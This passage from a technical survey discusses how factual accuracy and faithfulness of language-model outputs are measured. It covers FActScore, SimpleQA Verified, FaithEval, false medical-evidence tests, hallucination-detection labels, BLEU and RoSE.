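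However, the calculation is the same as for faithfulness. If the prompt had included the article and an instruction to use nothing else, the same labels would measure whether the system had kept to its input. A low score would then suggest that the system ignored or misread the article, rather than that it has little information about the person. PerplexityAI is a mixed case because it might have found the article through its own search. To interpret a FActScore, we therefore need to know what text the system had access to, as well as what the checker used.

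### From FActScore to current benchmarks

Lage and Ostermann rebuilt FActScore so that researchers could use any openly available model to split and check claims. They chose Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking. For biographies written by ten older systems, the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the original ones but were much lower. The two original versions gave GPT-4's biographies 73% and 60%, and the new one gave them 50%. All three versions checked claims against Wikipedia, so changing the checker made as much difference as changing the source might.

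They report that the ranking of systems stayed the same, which is true of one original version, but the other put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4. The method is still useful for comparing systems whose scores are far apart, but the new score doesn't show that half of what GPT-4 wrote was false.

Short-answer tests avoid splitting by asking for one fact at a time and comparing the response with an approved answer, which stands in for the truth. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, became a standard test of this kind. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Many of the original questions were repetitive, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and others had wrong or doubtful answers.

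After the researchers had removed duplicates and balanced the topics, 1,218 questions remained. They dropped another 145, about 12%, mostly because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted, and corrected some of the other answers. They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. Over these steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model hadn't changed. (It then fell to 55.6 when they removed the easiest questions.)

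Models have since improved by much more than that. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the verified questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The memory test in the FACTS suite by Cheng and colleagues has 2,104 questions and combines both criteria for factual accuracy. Each answer had to be supported by Wikipedia, and three annotators checked each approved answer against the wider web. Using both criteria is stricter than using either alone, and it removes most cases in which Wikipedia and the truth would differ.

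The suite's overall score averages this test with three others, which cover web search, images, and faithfulness to a document. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch in December 2025, with 68.8%. Because the four tests use different frames, models with similar averages can have different strengths. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 51.3% overall and GPT-4.1 scored 50.5%, but Claude was far better at keeping to a document (62.1% against 45.6%) and far worse at answering from memory (30.6% against 51.5%). Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the tests separately.

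A single accuracy figure combines errors that have different causes. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) distinguish facts that a model never learned from facts that it has stored but can't recall. A developer would need a different remedy for each. They found that the leading models had stored nearly all the facts but had trouble recalling many of them.

In their benchmark of Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman added a "partial hallucination" label for answers that get the main point right but include invented details. For example, an answer might give the correct year for the Eiffel Tower and then make up an opening speech. A grader that checks only the year would pass this answer, while FActScore would penalise the speech. The Arabic benchmark deliberately favours questions that had made models hallucinate, so its error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary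 use.

### Changing facts, disputes, opinions and fiction

Whether a claim is true can depend on the date. The Eiffel Tower was 324 metres tall until March 2022, when a new antenna raised it to 330. An encyclopedia from 2021 would support the old figure and contradict the new one. The automatic FActScore used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, so it would penalise a biography for correctly mentioning later events. For any one score, an evaluator has to choose between keeping the old copy, so that results stay comparable, and updating it, so that they stay closer to the truth. In either case, she should report the copy's date.

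Short-answer tests mostly avoid the problem by using stable facts. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues accept only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, such as who was the US president in 1995. For the search test, annotators also rejected questions whose answers were likely to change within five years. One published question still asks for a boxer's record, which is stable only if he has stopped fighting. The restriction keeps the tests usable for longer, but it excludes the questions on which outdated knowledge would do the most harm.

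Disputed claims are harder to judge because more research may not settle them. When building the memory test, Cheng and colleagues told annotators to rate an answer "inaccurate" if they could find no support for it, if reliable sources contradicted it, or if sources were divided. This rule is sensible for selecting questions, since the researchers could correct or discard the doubtful ones, but it would be a bad way to grade a model because an accurate description of a dispute could fail.

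Thomson and Reiter put uncheckable statements in a separate category. It covered statements that would take too long to check and statements that nobody could check, such as claims about what the players were worried about. They still counted these as errors because the systems they tested usually got such things wrong. Counting them as errors would be less fair to a better system, though only six of the 418 errors were in this category.

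People can disagree about whether a claim is supported even when they check it against a single trusted source. Min and colleagues found that their annotators agreed on about 91% of labels. Around 70% of the disagreements Min and colleagues examined were over claims that people could reasonably interpret differently. One claim called Gerhard Fischer an inventor, as did the title of his Wikipedia article, but he had commercialised the metal detector, not invented it. In another case, Wikipedia's text and table gave different starting years for an Australian ambassador, so it supported both.

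Opinions don't fit either criterion unless the text attributes them to someone. PerplexityAI copied a *Guardian* writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman and presented it as fact. An evaluator can't check whether Boseman's achievements were heroic, but she could easily check whether the writer called them heroic.

Fiction is often easier, because the work can be the named source. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department, and the expected answer is seven. That answer can be accurate relative to the series even though the character is fictional. The evaluator only has to notice that the claim is about a story, since the same sentence would be false in a report on real employees.

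### Short and safe answers

A system can get a high FActScore by saying very little, because the score measures precision, not recall, and ignores prompts the system declines to answer. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 claims on average and Vicuna's about 46. Vicuna therefore gave readers more than twice as many of both supported and unsupported claims. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score.

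Longer answers tend to be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims had support, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. They tested several explanations and concluded that accuracy falls mainly because the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then runs out of it. But if the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography still contains almost five times as many supported claims.

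Short-answer tests have a similar problem with questions that a model declines. If a model attempts $a$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, its accuracy is $c/N$ and its accuracy on attempted questions is $c/a$. SimpleQA Verified uses F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{N + a}$$

Under plain accuracy, guessing never lowers a model's score. Under F1, a guess helps on average only if its chance of being right is greater than half the model's current score. A model with an F1 of 0.60, for example, should guess whenever it is more than 30% sure. F1 therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

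The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the memory test by Cheng and colleagues, o3 was slightly ahead on accuracy, with 57.0% of questions answered correctly compared with 55.7% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of questions and o3 declined only 1.9%, which put GPT-5 ahead on F1, by 59.7 to 57.6. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 31% of the questions, compared with about 41% for o3.

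## When a text is right by one frame and wrong by another

The input can support a claim, contradict it or leave it open, and in each case the claim can be true or false, which gives six combinations. The table contains the four statements about the Eiffel Tower, with C and D classified by the city they name, and new examples in the two remaining cells.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports it** | "Eiffel's company built it." | A: "It opened in 1899." |
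| **The passage contradicts it** | B: "It opened in 1889." | "It opened in 1925." |
| **The passage leaves it open** | C: "Eiffel's company built it in Paris." | D: "Eiffel's company built it in Lyon." |

Someone checking faithfulness and someone checking truth will both accept the statement about the builder and reject D and the date of 1925. They will disagree about A, which is faithful but false, and about B and C, which are true but unfaithful.

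### Faithfulness as a stand-in for truth

Researchers sometimes measure faithfulness and then draw conclusions about truth. This is tempting because the input is already at hand, whereas checking statements against the world is slow and expensive. The practice depends on an argument that papers rarely spell out:

1. Everything in the input is true.
2. The input contains every relevant fact, so every true claim the output might make follows from it.
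3. By premise 1, any claim that the input supports is true.
4. By premise 2, any claim that the input doesn't support is false.
5. **So:** a claim is true if the input supports it and false if it doesn't.

The argument is valid, but neither premise holds for the Eiffel passage. A is a counterexample to premise 1, because the passage supports it but it is false. C is a counterexample to premise 2, because it is true but doesn't follow from the passage. B violates both premises, because the passage lacks the right date and rules it out. Only D fits the argument, so an evaluator who tried the method on outputs like D would conclude that it works perfectly.

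Premise 1 is easier to repair. If we correct the year in the passage, A becomes unfaithful as well as false, B becomes faithful as well as true, and the two frames agree about both. But C is still a true addition, and correcting errors can't prevent such cases, because a short text can't contain everything. Premise 2, which database designers call the closed-world assumption, is reasonable only for complete records. For example, if a full list of a league's matches doesn't include one between two particular teams, they didn't play each other in that league.

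Premise 1 alone still implies half of the conclusion, that a fully faithful output is true. That may be enough for a publisher who wants to avoid printing falsehoods and doesn't mind losing some true statements. It isn't enough for a researcher counting a system's factual errors, because she would count every true addition as an error.

### True additions in summaries

The size of her miscount would depend on how many of the additions are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured this for 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, then one of the best summarisation systems. They extracted 2,838 entities, such as names, dates and numbers, checked whether each one followed from the article, and looked up those that didn't, usually on Wikipedia or Google.

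| Entity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| False or unverifiable addition | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the additions were true. The real share could be higher, because the annotators put an entity in the third row if they found nothing to prove or disprove it. A researcher who treated all 917 unsupported entities as false would have been wrong about at least 48% of them.

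One of the articles mentioned a "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gave neither his first name nor his office, but both were correct, and they help a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

Most of the additions that Maynez and colleagues had found a year earlier were false. The two studies counted different things, individual entities in one and longer passages and whole summaries in the other. BART may also have encoded more knowledge of the world than the earlier systems. All of these systems learned from the same BBC data, which encouraged additions, so we can't infer much from either study about how often a current model makes such additions.

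Cao and colleagues also tried to tell true additions from false ones without looking anything up. For each entity, they calculated two probabilities, one from a language model that saw only the rest of the summary and one from a model that also saw the article. They expected that seeing the article would not make a false entity much more likely. They trained a classifier on these two probabilities and on whether the entity appeared in the article. The classifier judged truth correctly for 91% of entities, compared with 81% for simply checking whether the entity appeared in the article. For judging faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports the entity, the simple check was just as good as the classifier, at 93%.

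Maynez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had not agreed on whether a summary may add true information that isn't in the source article. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions that were factual and improved the summary, as did Cao and colleagues. This seems right for a general reader, but it is riskier for a reader who will cite the article as the source of everything in the summary. Additions from a model's memory can also be out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that learned his title in 2015 would be wrong to give him that title in a summary of a new article.

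Juncker's title is a standard example of an extrinsic hallucination under the older definition, but it presumably doesn't count under some newer ones, such as Cossio's, which requires a conflict with the training data or reality. Two papers using different definitions could therefore report very different rates of "extrinsic hallucination" for the same summaries.

### Giving models false passages

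True additions show what happens when the input is incomplete. To study what happens when it is false, researchers write false inputs on purpose. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a benchmark of about 4,900 questions with three kinds of altered context:

- In about 2,400, the context lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown".
- In about 1,500, two documents give different answers, and the model should reply "conflict".
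- In about 1,000, the context supports a false answer, and the model should give that answer.

The third kind is based on school science questions. One is why a tree branch floats on water. The model receives several paragraphs about the magnetic properties of wood, with invented details about iron-like compounds and early shipbuilders. It has to choose "Wood is magnetic" over "Wood is buoyant" because the prompt restricts it to the information in the context.

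Without any context, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false contexts, only 47.5% of its answers matched the one the context supported. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages weren't hard to understand. Ming and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date.

In this test a model fails by giving the true answer. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews the benchmark, notes that this is especially demanding because developers train models to be factually accurate, and that models often fell back on common knowledge when they failed. A grader using a science textbook would have reversed many of the marks. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, argue that the conflict extends to training, and that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context.

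*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) scores truth and support separately. It gives a model the same question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one that doesn't. A faithful model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. If it answers in the second case, the evaluator records whether the answer was correct. A correct answer without support suggests that the model used its memory, which is unfaithful in the same way as C. A wrong answer fails in both frames.

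Whether a model should follow its context also depends on what the user has asked for. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. They first established a model's own answer to each question by asking it in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. Then they gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

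When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its beliefs. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with matching passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones. So the model relied too much on memory in the first task and too much on the passage in the second. Conflicts between the passage and memory made little difference to any of the models when they only had to copy out the relevant sentence.

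The memory scores don't measure truth. Sun and colleagues took their questions from datasets in which reliable sources support more than one answer, and the plausible passages came from those sources. A model that changed its answer after reading one of those passages failed the task but may not have said anything false.

### False medical evidence

*FaithEval* counts following a false passage as success, but Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, treat it as a possible danger. They started with 203 questions about medical treatments, each with clinical trial reports sufficient to answer it. They then replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. This gave 809 altered questions.

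Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if nothing was wrong. They could answer "uncertain", but did so less often when given the trial reports, and then treated heroin much like a real medicine. Even when the models were prompted to be sceptical, swapping the treatment raised each one's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. In up to 80% of responses about toxic substances, the written reasoning gave no sign that the model had noticed a problem.

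These results seem to contradict *FaithEval*, in which GPT-4o's answers often did not follow a false passage. The models are different, but the questions probably also help explain the different results. When a passage says that wood is magnetic, the answer options still include the familiar "Wood is buoyant". There is no such familiar answer to a question about a heroin trial that never took place, and the style of a clinical report may make the evidence more persuasive.

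We should also be careful about calling these answers wrong. The questions begin "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the studies found is doing what the user asked. A good answer would also warn the reader that the treatment is dangerous. Mo and colleagues' main measure can't fully distinguish such an answer from a reckless one, because it records only which option the model chose. The lack of warnings in the written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a safety problem than the choice of answer.

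Mo and colleagues don't claim to know where faithfulness should give way to safety, but they tried two remedies on two small models. They had a second model flag implausible evidence, and they had the model answer from memory before it saw the evidence. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence, even when explicitly warned.

### A test of truth that penalises true statements

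The researchers discussed so far knew which frame they were using. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a benchmark is meant to measure truth but its labels measure support.

To test a method for detecting hallucinations, researchers need answers already labelled as hallucinated or not. They usually have a model answer a set of questions that come with short approved answers, then label its responses automatically by comparing them with the approved ones. The paper calls an answer "reference-faithful" if the approved answers fully support it. This test works like faithfulness, except that it compares the answer with a target output instead of the input.

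Let $C_a$ be the set of claims in a model's answer $a$, and $R$ the set of approved answers. The symbol $\models$ means "provides sufficient evidence for", $\neg c$ is the denial of a claim $c$, and a label of 1 means "hallucination". The two possible labels are

$$y_{\text{faith}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \models c \text{ for every } c \text{ in } C_a \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

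$$y_{\text{fact}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \models \neg c \text{, or } c \text{ is a false specific detail, for some } c \text{ in } C_a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By the first formula, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the approved answers don't support. By the second, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the approved answers contradict, or a specific detail, such as a name or date, that is false. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened and the approved answer is "1889":

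| Model's answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| "1889." | 0 | 0 |
| "1889. Eiffel's company built it." | 1 | 0 |
| "1889, in Lyon." | 1 | 1 |
| "1899." | 1 | 1 |

The labels differ only in the second row, where the model adds something true. The approved answers here are a few words long, so premise 2 of the stand-in argument fails almost every time a model explains its answer in a full sentence.

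The second formula, $y_{\text{fact}}$, fixes the problem of incomplete references but still assumes that the approved answers are true. If the approved answer was mistakenly "1899", the correct answer "1889" would contradict it and get a label of 1.

Valjakka and colleagues chose 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question. One person labelled all 900 question-answer pairs by the second formula, consulting outside sources where the approved answer wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 271, for a kappa of 0.808. The first person found hallucinations in 38% to 51% of answers, depending on the model.

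Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers under different prompts. The first prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the approved answer contradicts or doesn't support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The second defined it as a contradiction or factual error, and stressed that extra correct details are not hallucinations. The table compares the judges' labels with the human ones for Mistral's 300 answers. A false alarm is an answer that only the judge called a hallucination, and a miss is one that only the human did.

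| Judge | Kappa, support prompt | Kappa, truth prompt | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 0.619 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 0.626 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 0.601 | 72 → 23 | 19 → 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 0.496 | 60 → 15 | 33 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.428 | 89 → 34 | 28 → 52 |
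| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 0.218 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 called 297 of the 300 answers hallucinations, including 144 of the 147 that the human had accepted. Its agreement with the human was barely better than chance, but the truth prompt raised its kappa to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, because it already agreed with the human fairly well. Mistral's answers are an extreme case, but the pattern was similar for the other two models' answers, where GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.306 to 0.779 and from 0.240 to 0.766.

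Claude was the better judge of factual correctness under the first prompt, but that prompt asked about support. A judge that follows it literally should reject almost any answer that adds a detail, as GPT-5.4 did. Claude may have agreed with the human partly because it followed the instruction less strictly. Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for the first criterion, so we can't tell which judge applied it better. A researcher who wanted to measure support might well prefer GPT-5.4.

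The truth prompt was also longer and more structured than the support prompt, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, the support prompts had kappas of 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (structured), and the truth prompts had kappas of 0.714 (short) and 0.739 (structured). The definition therefore mattered far more than the format. A third main prompt, with more detailed rules for judging truth, did not consistently improve the results.

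Llama-3-8B is an exception. With the truth prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. It had passed a simple check of whether it could follow the rules, so the difficulty was probably in applying them to realistic answers. The judge has to decide whether added details are true, but the prompt includes no source for checking them. It therefore has to rely on facts learned in training, and a small model doesn't retain very many.

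The researchers also tried a natural language inference model, with the approved answer as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis. At the usual threshold, its kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053, and over 98% of its errors were false alarms. We should expect this, since strict entailment is the purest form of $y_{\text{faith}}$. Tuning the threshold on the test answers themselves raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395, still well below the best judges' kappa.

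A further experiment tested directly whether true elaborations caused the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues had a language model delete everything except the core answer from 140 answers that both people had accepted. For example, when the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, the model kept "Melbourne" and deleted the remark that it is the capital of Victoria. People checked the shortened answers and discarded two. The remaining 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

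GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the support prompt. It wrongly flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and only four went from accepted to flagged. Elaborations therefore caused a large share of the false alarms. The 32 that remained must have come from other causes or from elaborations that the deletion left in place.

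The study has clear limits. The answers came from three small models, the questions were in English and had short approved answers, and a length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. Judges agreed with the human less often on the cut-off answers, although changing the prompt still helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini. One person's labels were the only standard. Most importantly, "false alarm" here means an error by the second formula, and many of the same labels would be correct by the first.

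The results still matter for earlier work, because several well-known papers on hallucination detection labelled answers by how closely they resembled an approved answer. In their main tests on short questions, Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed semantic entropy, asked GPT-4 whether an answer meant the same as the expected one. Valjakka and colleagues also class this as a test of support. The reported accuracy of these detectors is how well they predict such labels, which may or may not be close to how well they predict falsehood.

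### Which frame should rule

A more formal definition still requires choosing a frame. Cossio describes a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof assumes a function $f$ that gives the one correct output for every input, and counts any departure from $f$ as a hallucination. For the Eiffel passage, $f$ would have to return either 1899 or 1889, so whoever defines $f$ has to choose the frame first.

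The choice of frame should depend on whether the user wants to know about the document or about the world. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness claimed, especially if it is false. If the witness mistakenly said 1899 and the summary corrects it to 1889, the lawyer loses the chance to challenge the mistake. A translator who corrects an author's errors without saying so has changed the text. Someone auditing a document is looking for its errors, so a system that silently corrects them defeats the purpose. In all these cases, the output that keeps the source's error is right, and the output that corrects it is harmful because it looks reasonable.

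*Thomson* (2026), a report on further training for frontier models, applies this reasoning to law. It uses *FaithEval*'s questions with missing or conflicting information, but not those with false contexts. It says the questions it uses match legal practice directly, because a model should decline to answer when case materials are incomplete and notice when they contradict each other.

Another reason to prefer the input is that a model that overrides it substitutes information from its training data, which may be wrong. Users often supply documents because they are newer than the training data or were never part of it. If a company's latest report lists a new chief executive, for example, a model that relies on its training data instead may wrongly name the old one.

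The case for truth is strongest when the user will act on the answer and has no interest in the document. A patient who asks whether a treatment is safe wants the true answer, not a faithful account of a fraudulent trial. The same goes for open questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower opened. The system may have found the passage through a search, so the user may never have seen it and has no reason to want its mistakes. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) uses the term "situated faithfulness" for adjusting trust in a context to the situation.

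A response can often satisfy both frames. The lawyer and the teacher could both use the answer "The passage gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889," because the lawyer needs the date in the document and the teacher needs the correct one. Both claims in the answer are true, but a strict grounding test would fail it because the passage contradicts the second. An evaluator can avoid this by checking claims about the document against the document, and claims about the world against an outside source.

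When a source makes a misleading claim, the response has to point out the problem as well as attribute the claim. "According to these trials, heroin lowers blood pressure" could accurately report the trials in the prompt and still mislead a patient.

Asking models to flag conflicts can also lower their accuracy when there are none. Ming and colleagues told models to reply "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information, then gave them ordinary contexts that didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%, presumably because they sometimes reported conflicts that weren't there. A loss of a few points is probably worth accepting in medicine, but less so in a system that answers thousands of routine questions from reliable manuals.

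Evaluators can also report results for both frames. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions about a company's documents, scores correctness and faithfulness separately. A response can be faithful but incorrect, for example if the system reports that it lacks evidence for a question it could have answered. Another may give the expected answer but add unsupported claims. The faithfulness score is only a rough automatic check, and the paper warns against comparing it directly across all the setups it tested.

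Separate scores for support and truth don't show how many claims are both supported and true. If the input supports 80 of a system's 100 claims and 80 of the 100 are true, these could be the same 80 claims, with the other 20 both false and unsupported. Or the overlap could be as small as 60, with 20 claims that are faithful but false, like A, and 20 that are true but unsupported, like B and C. The first system should be changed to invent less, while the second should be given better documents and perhaps allowed to add facts from outside them. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to label every claim in both frames and publish the counts for all six cells of the table.

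## Comparing a text with a human-written target

Many evaluations compare the output with a *target output* rather than with the input or a source of facts. A target output is an answer to the same input that somebody wrote or approved in advance. Summarisation test sets usually pair each article with a journalist's summary, and translation test sets pair each passage with a professional's translation. The short approved answers that some benchmarks treat as the truth are also targets.

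### The fourth frame in the 2025 taxonomy

The 2020 classification did not treat targets as a separate frame of reference. It was based on a survey of human evaluations, whereas the 2025 taxonomy also covers automatic metrics. To extend the 2020 classification, Belz and colleagues surveyed another 120 papers, and nearly all the new criteria they found came from metrics. Many of the best-known metrics measure how similar an output is to a target, which is presumably why the 2025 taxonomy gives targets their own frame.

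The taxonomy also branches by frame before it branches by type of quality or aspect of the text. A researcher finds the right branch by listing what the evaluation method uses. If it uses only outputs, or only outputs and inputs, one of the first two frames applies, as before. If it uses targets, with or without the inputs, the criterion belongs to the new frame. If it uses anything else outside the system, the frame is external.

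One advantage of this order is that a description of the procedure is often enough to answer the question, even if the paper never defines "fluency".

The taxonomy defines targets as texts from the same distribution as the system's training data, meaning the kind of text the system learned to produce. This definition suits a summariser trained on one newspaper's articles and summaries, but it suits a large language model less well, since nobody trained the model specifically to write that newspaper's summaries. The taxonomy also includes performance on datasets *unlike* the training data under the same frame. In practice, the more useful test is whether the comparison text is an approved answer to the particular input. A novelist's collected works, used to check whether a story imitates her style, would be an external reference because none of them is such an answer.

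*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), the version published in the ACL conference's Findings, has 114 criteria. The longer preprint from September 2025 has 111. Both versions have the same four frames.

### What BLEU measures

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for translation in 2002, is the classic measure of likeness to a target. Let $p_n$ be the proportion of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the target, $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the target. Then

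$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises outputs that are shorter than the target.

Suppose the target is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". One system writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", and another writes "In 1889 the Eiffel Tower received its first visitors". Ignoring capital letters, the calculation is:

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
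|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy with the wrong year | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |
| Correct paraphrase | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The false sentence scores much higher than the paraphrase. Most software replaces the zero with a small number, which would raise the paraphrase's score to about 0.2, still below the false sentence's. BLEU gives the year no more weight than any other word, and it penalises the paraphrase for every word sequence that the writer of the target happened not to use.

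Averaging over many sentences helps if wrong dates and unusual phrasings are equally common in all the systems, but not if one system paraphrases more than another. Belz and colleagues make the general point that a higher BLEU score only means a system's outputs are more similar to the given sample of targets.

How well differences from the target indicate errors depends on the task. A speech recording has roughly one correct transcript, so the proportion of words that differ from the target is close to an error rate. A document can have many good summaries, so a summary may differ greatly from the target and still be good.

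### A sample of good answers, or a judgement about what matters

We can therefore treat a target as one sample from a large set of good outputs. An output that differs from the target may contain a mistake or may be another good output, and we can't tell which from its similarity to the target. More targets would help, but no test set could contain every good summary of an article.

A human-written target also shows what its writer chose to include, which the input can't show. Suppose a user wants one sentence about the Eiffel Tower from a long encyclopedia article. A sentence about the colour of the paint could be faithful to the article and true, but still a bad choice. If the target gives the year of opening, at least one person who read the article thought the year mattered more. An evaluator who has only the article must decide what matters herself, and another evaluator may decide differently.

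Both views are partly right, because the target is useful for its choice of facts but mostly not for its wording, so methods that compare content are preferable. The Pyramid method, from 2004, goes further by using several human summaries and giving more weight to facts that more writers included.

### People who see the text, the article or the target

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduces RoSE, a benchmark that uses a simplified version of this method. The researchers split each target summary into small facts, and crowd workers checked which facts appeared in each system's summary. The score is therefore recall, measured against the target instead of the input. RoSE contains about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems on three datasets.

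Recall rewards length, so Liu and colleagues also calculated a normalised score. If $f$ is the original score, $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty,

$$\tilde{f} = f \times e^{\min\left(0,\ (1 - |s|/|r|)/\alpha\right)}$$

The penalty applies only to summaries longer than the target. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the system GSum expressed 44.5% of the facts in an average of 78 words, and BRIO expressed 44.0% in 70 words. The penalty lowered GSum's score to 34.9 and BRIO's to 37.2, putting BRIO ahead.

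The researchers then compared fact matching with three simpler protocols, using 100 of the articles and 12 systems. In each protocol, annotators scored summaries from 1 to 5. They rated how much they liked the summary when they saw it alone, whether it covered the important information when they saw it with the article, and how similar the two were in content when they saw it with the target.

Agreement between annotators was much higher for fact matching. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, was about 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the summary alone, 0.22 with the article and 0.27 with the target. This is partly because answering a yes/no question about one fact is easier than scoring a whole summary. The higher agreement doesn't show that the facts in the target were the right ones to ask about.

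The table gives the Pearson correlations between the protocols' average scores for the 12 systems, and between each protocol's scores and summary length.

| | Summary alone | With article | With target | Fact matching (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| With article | 0.93 | | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| With target | −0.06 | −0.25 | | 0.76 |
| Length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

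Annotators who saw the article ranked the systems almost exactly as those who didn't. Liu and colleagues suspect that people's general preferences influenced judgements that were supposed to depend on the article. In a follow-up with four annotators, each person's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores for the summary alone, but at only 0.19 with other people's scores with the article.

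Length explains a good deal of the pattern. The targets averaged 55 words and all 12 systems wrote more than that, so extra words tended to make a summary less like its target while giving it more room to cover the article. We can estimate what remains when length is held constant with a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

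Here $z$ is length. The correlation between scores for the summary alone and scores with the article falls from 0.93 to 0.74, so length only partly explains their agreement. The correlation between scores with the article and scores with the target rises from −0.25 to 0.58. These figures are rough because there were only 12 systems, but they suggest that the two groups of annotators disagreed mainly about how long a summary should be.

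Length can't explain the results for GPT-3, which wrote summaries exactly as long as BART's:

| Summaries by | Summary alone | With article | With target | Facts matched | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
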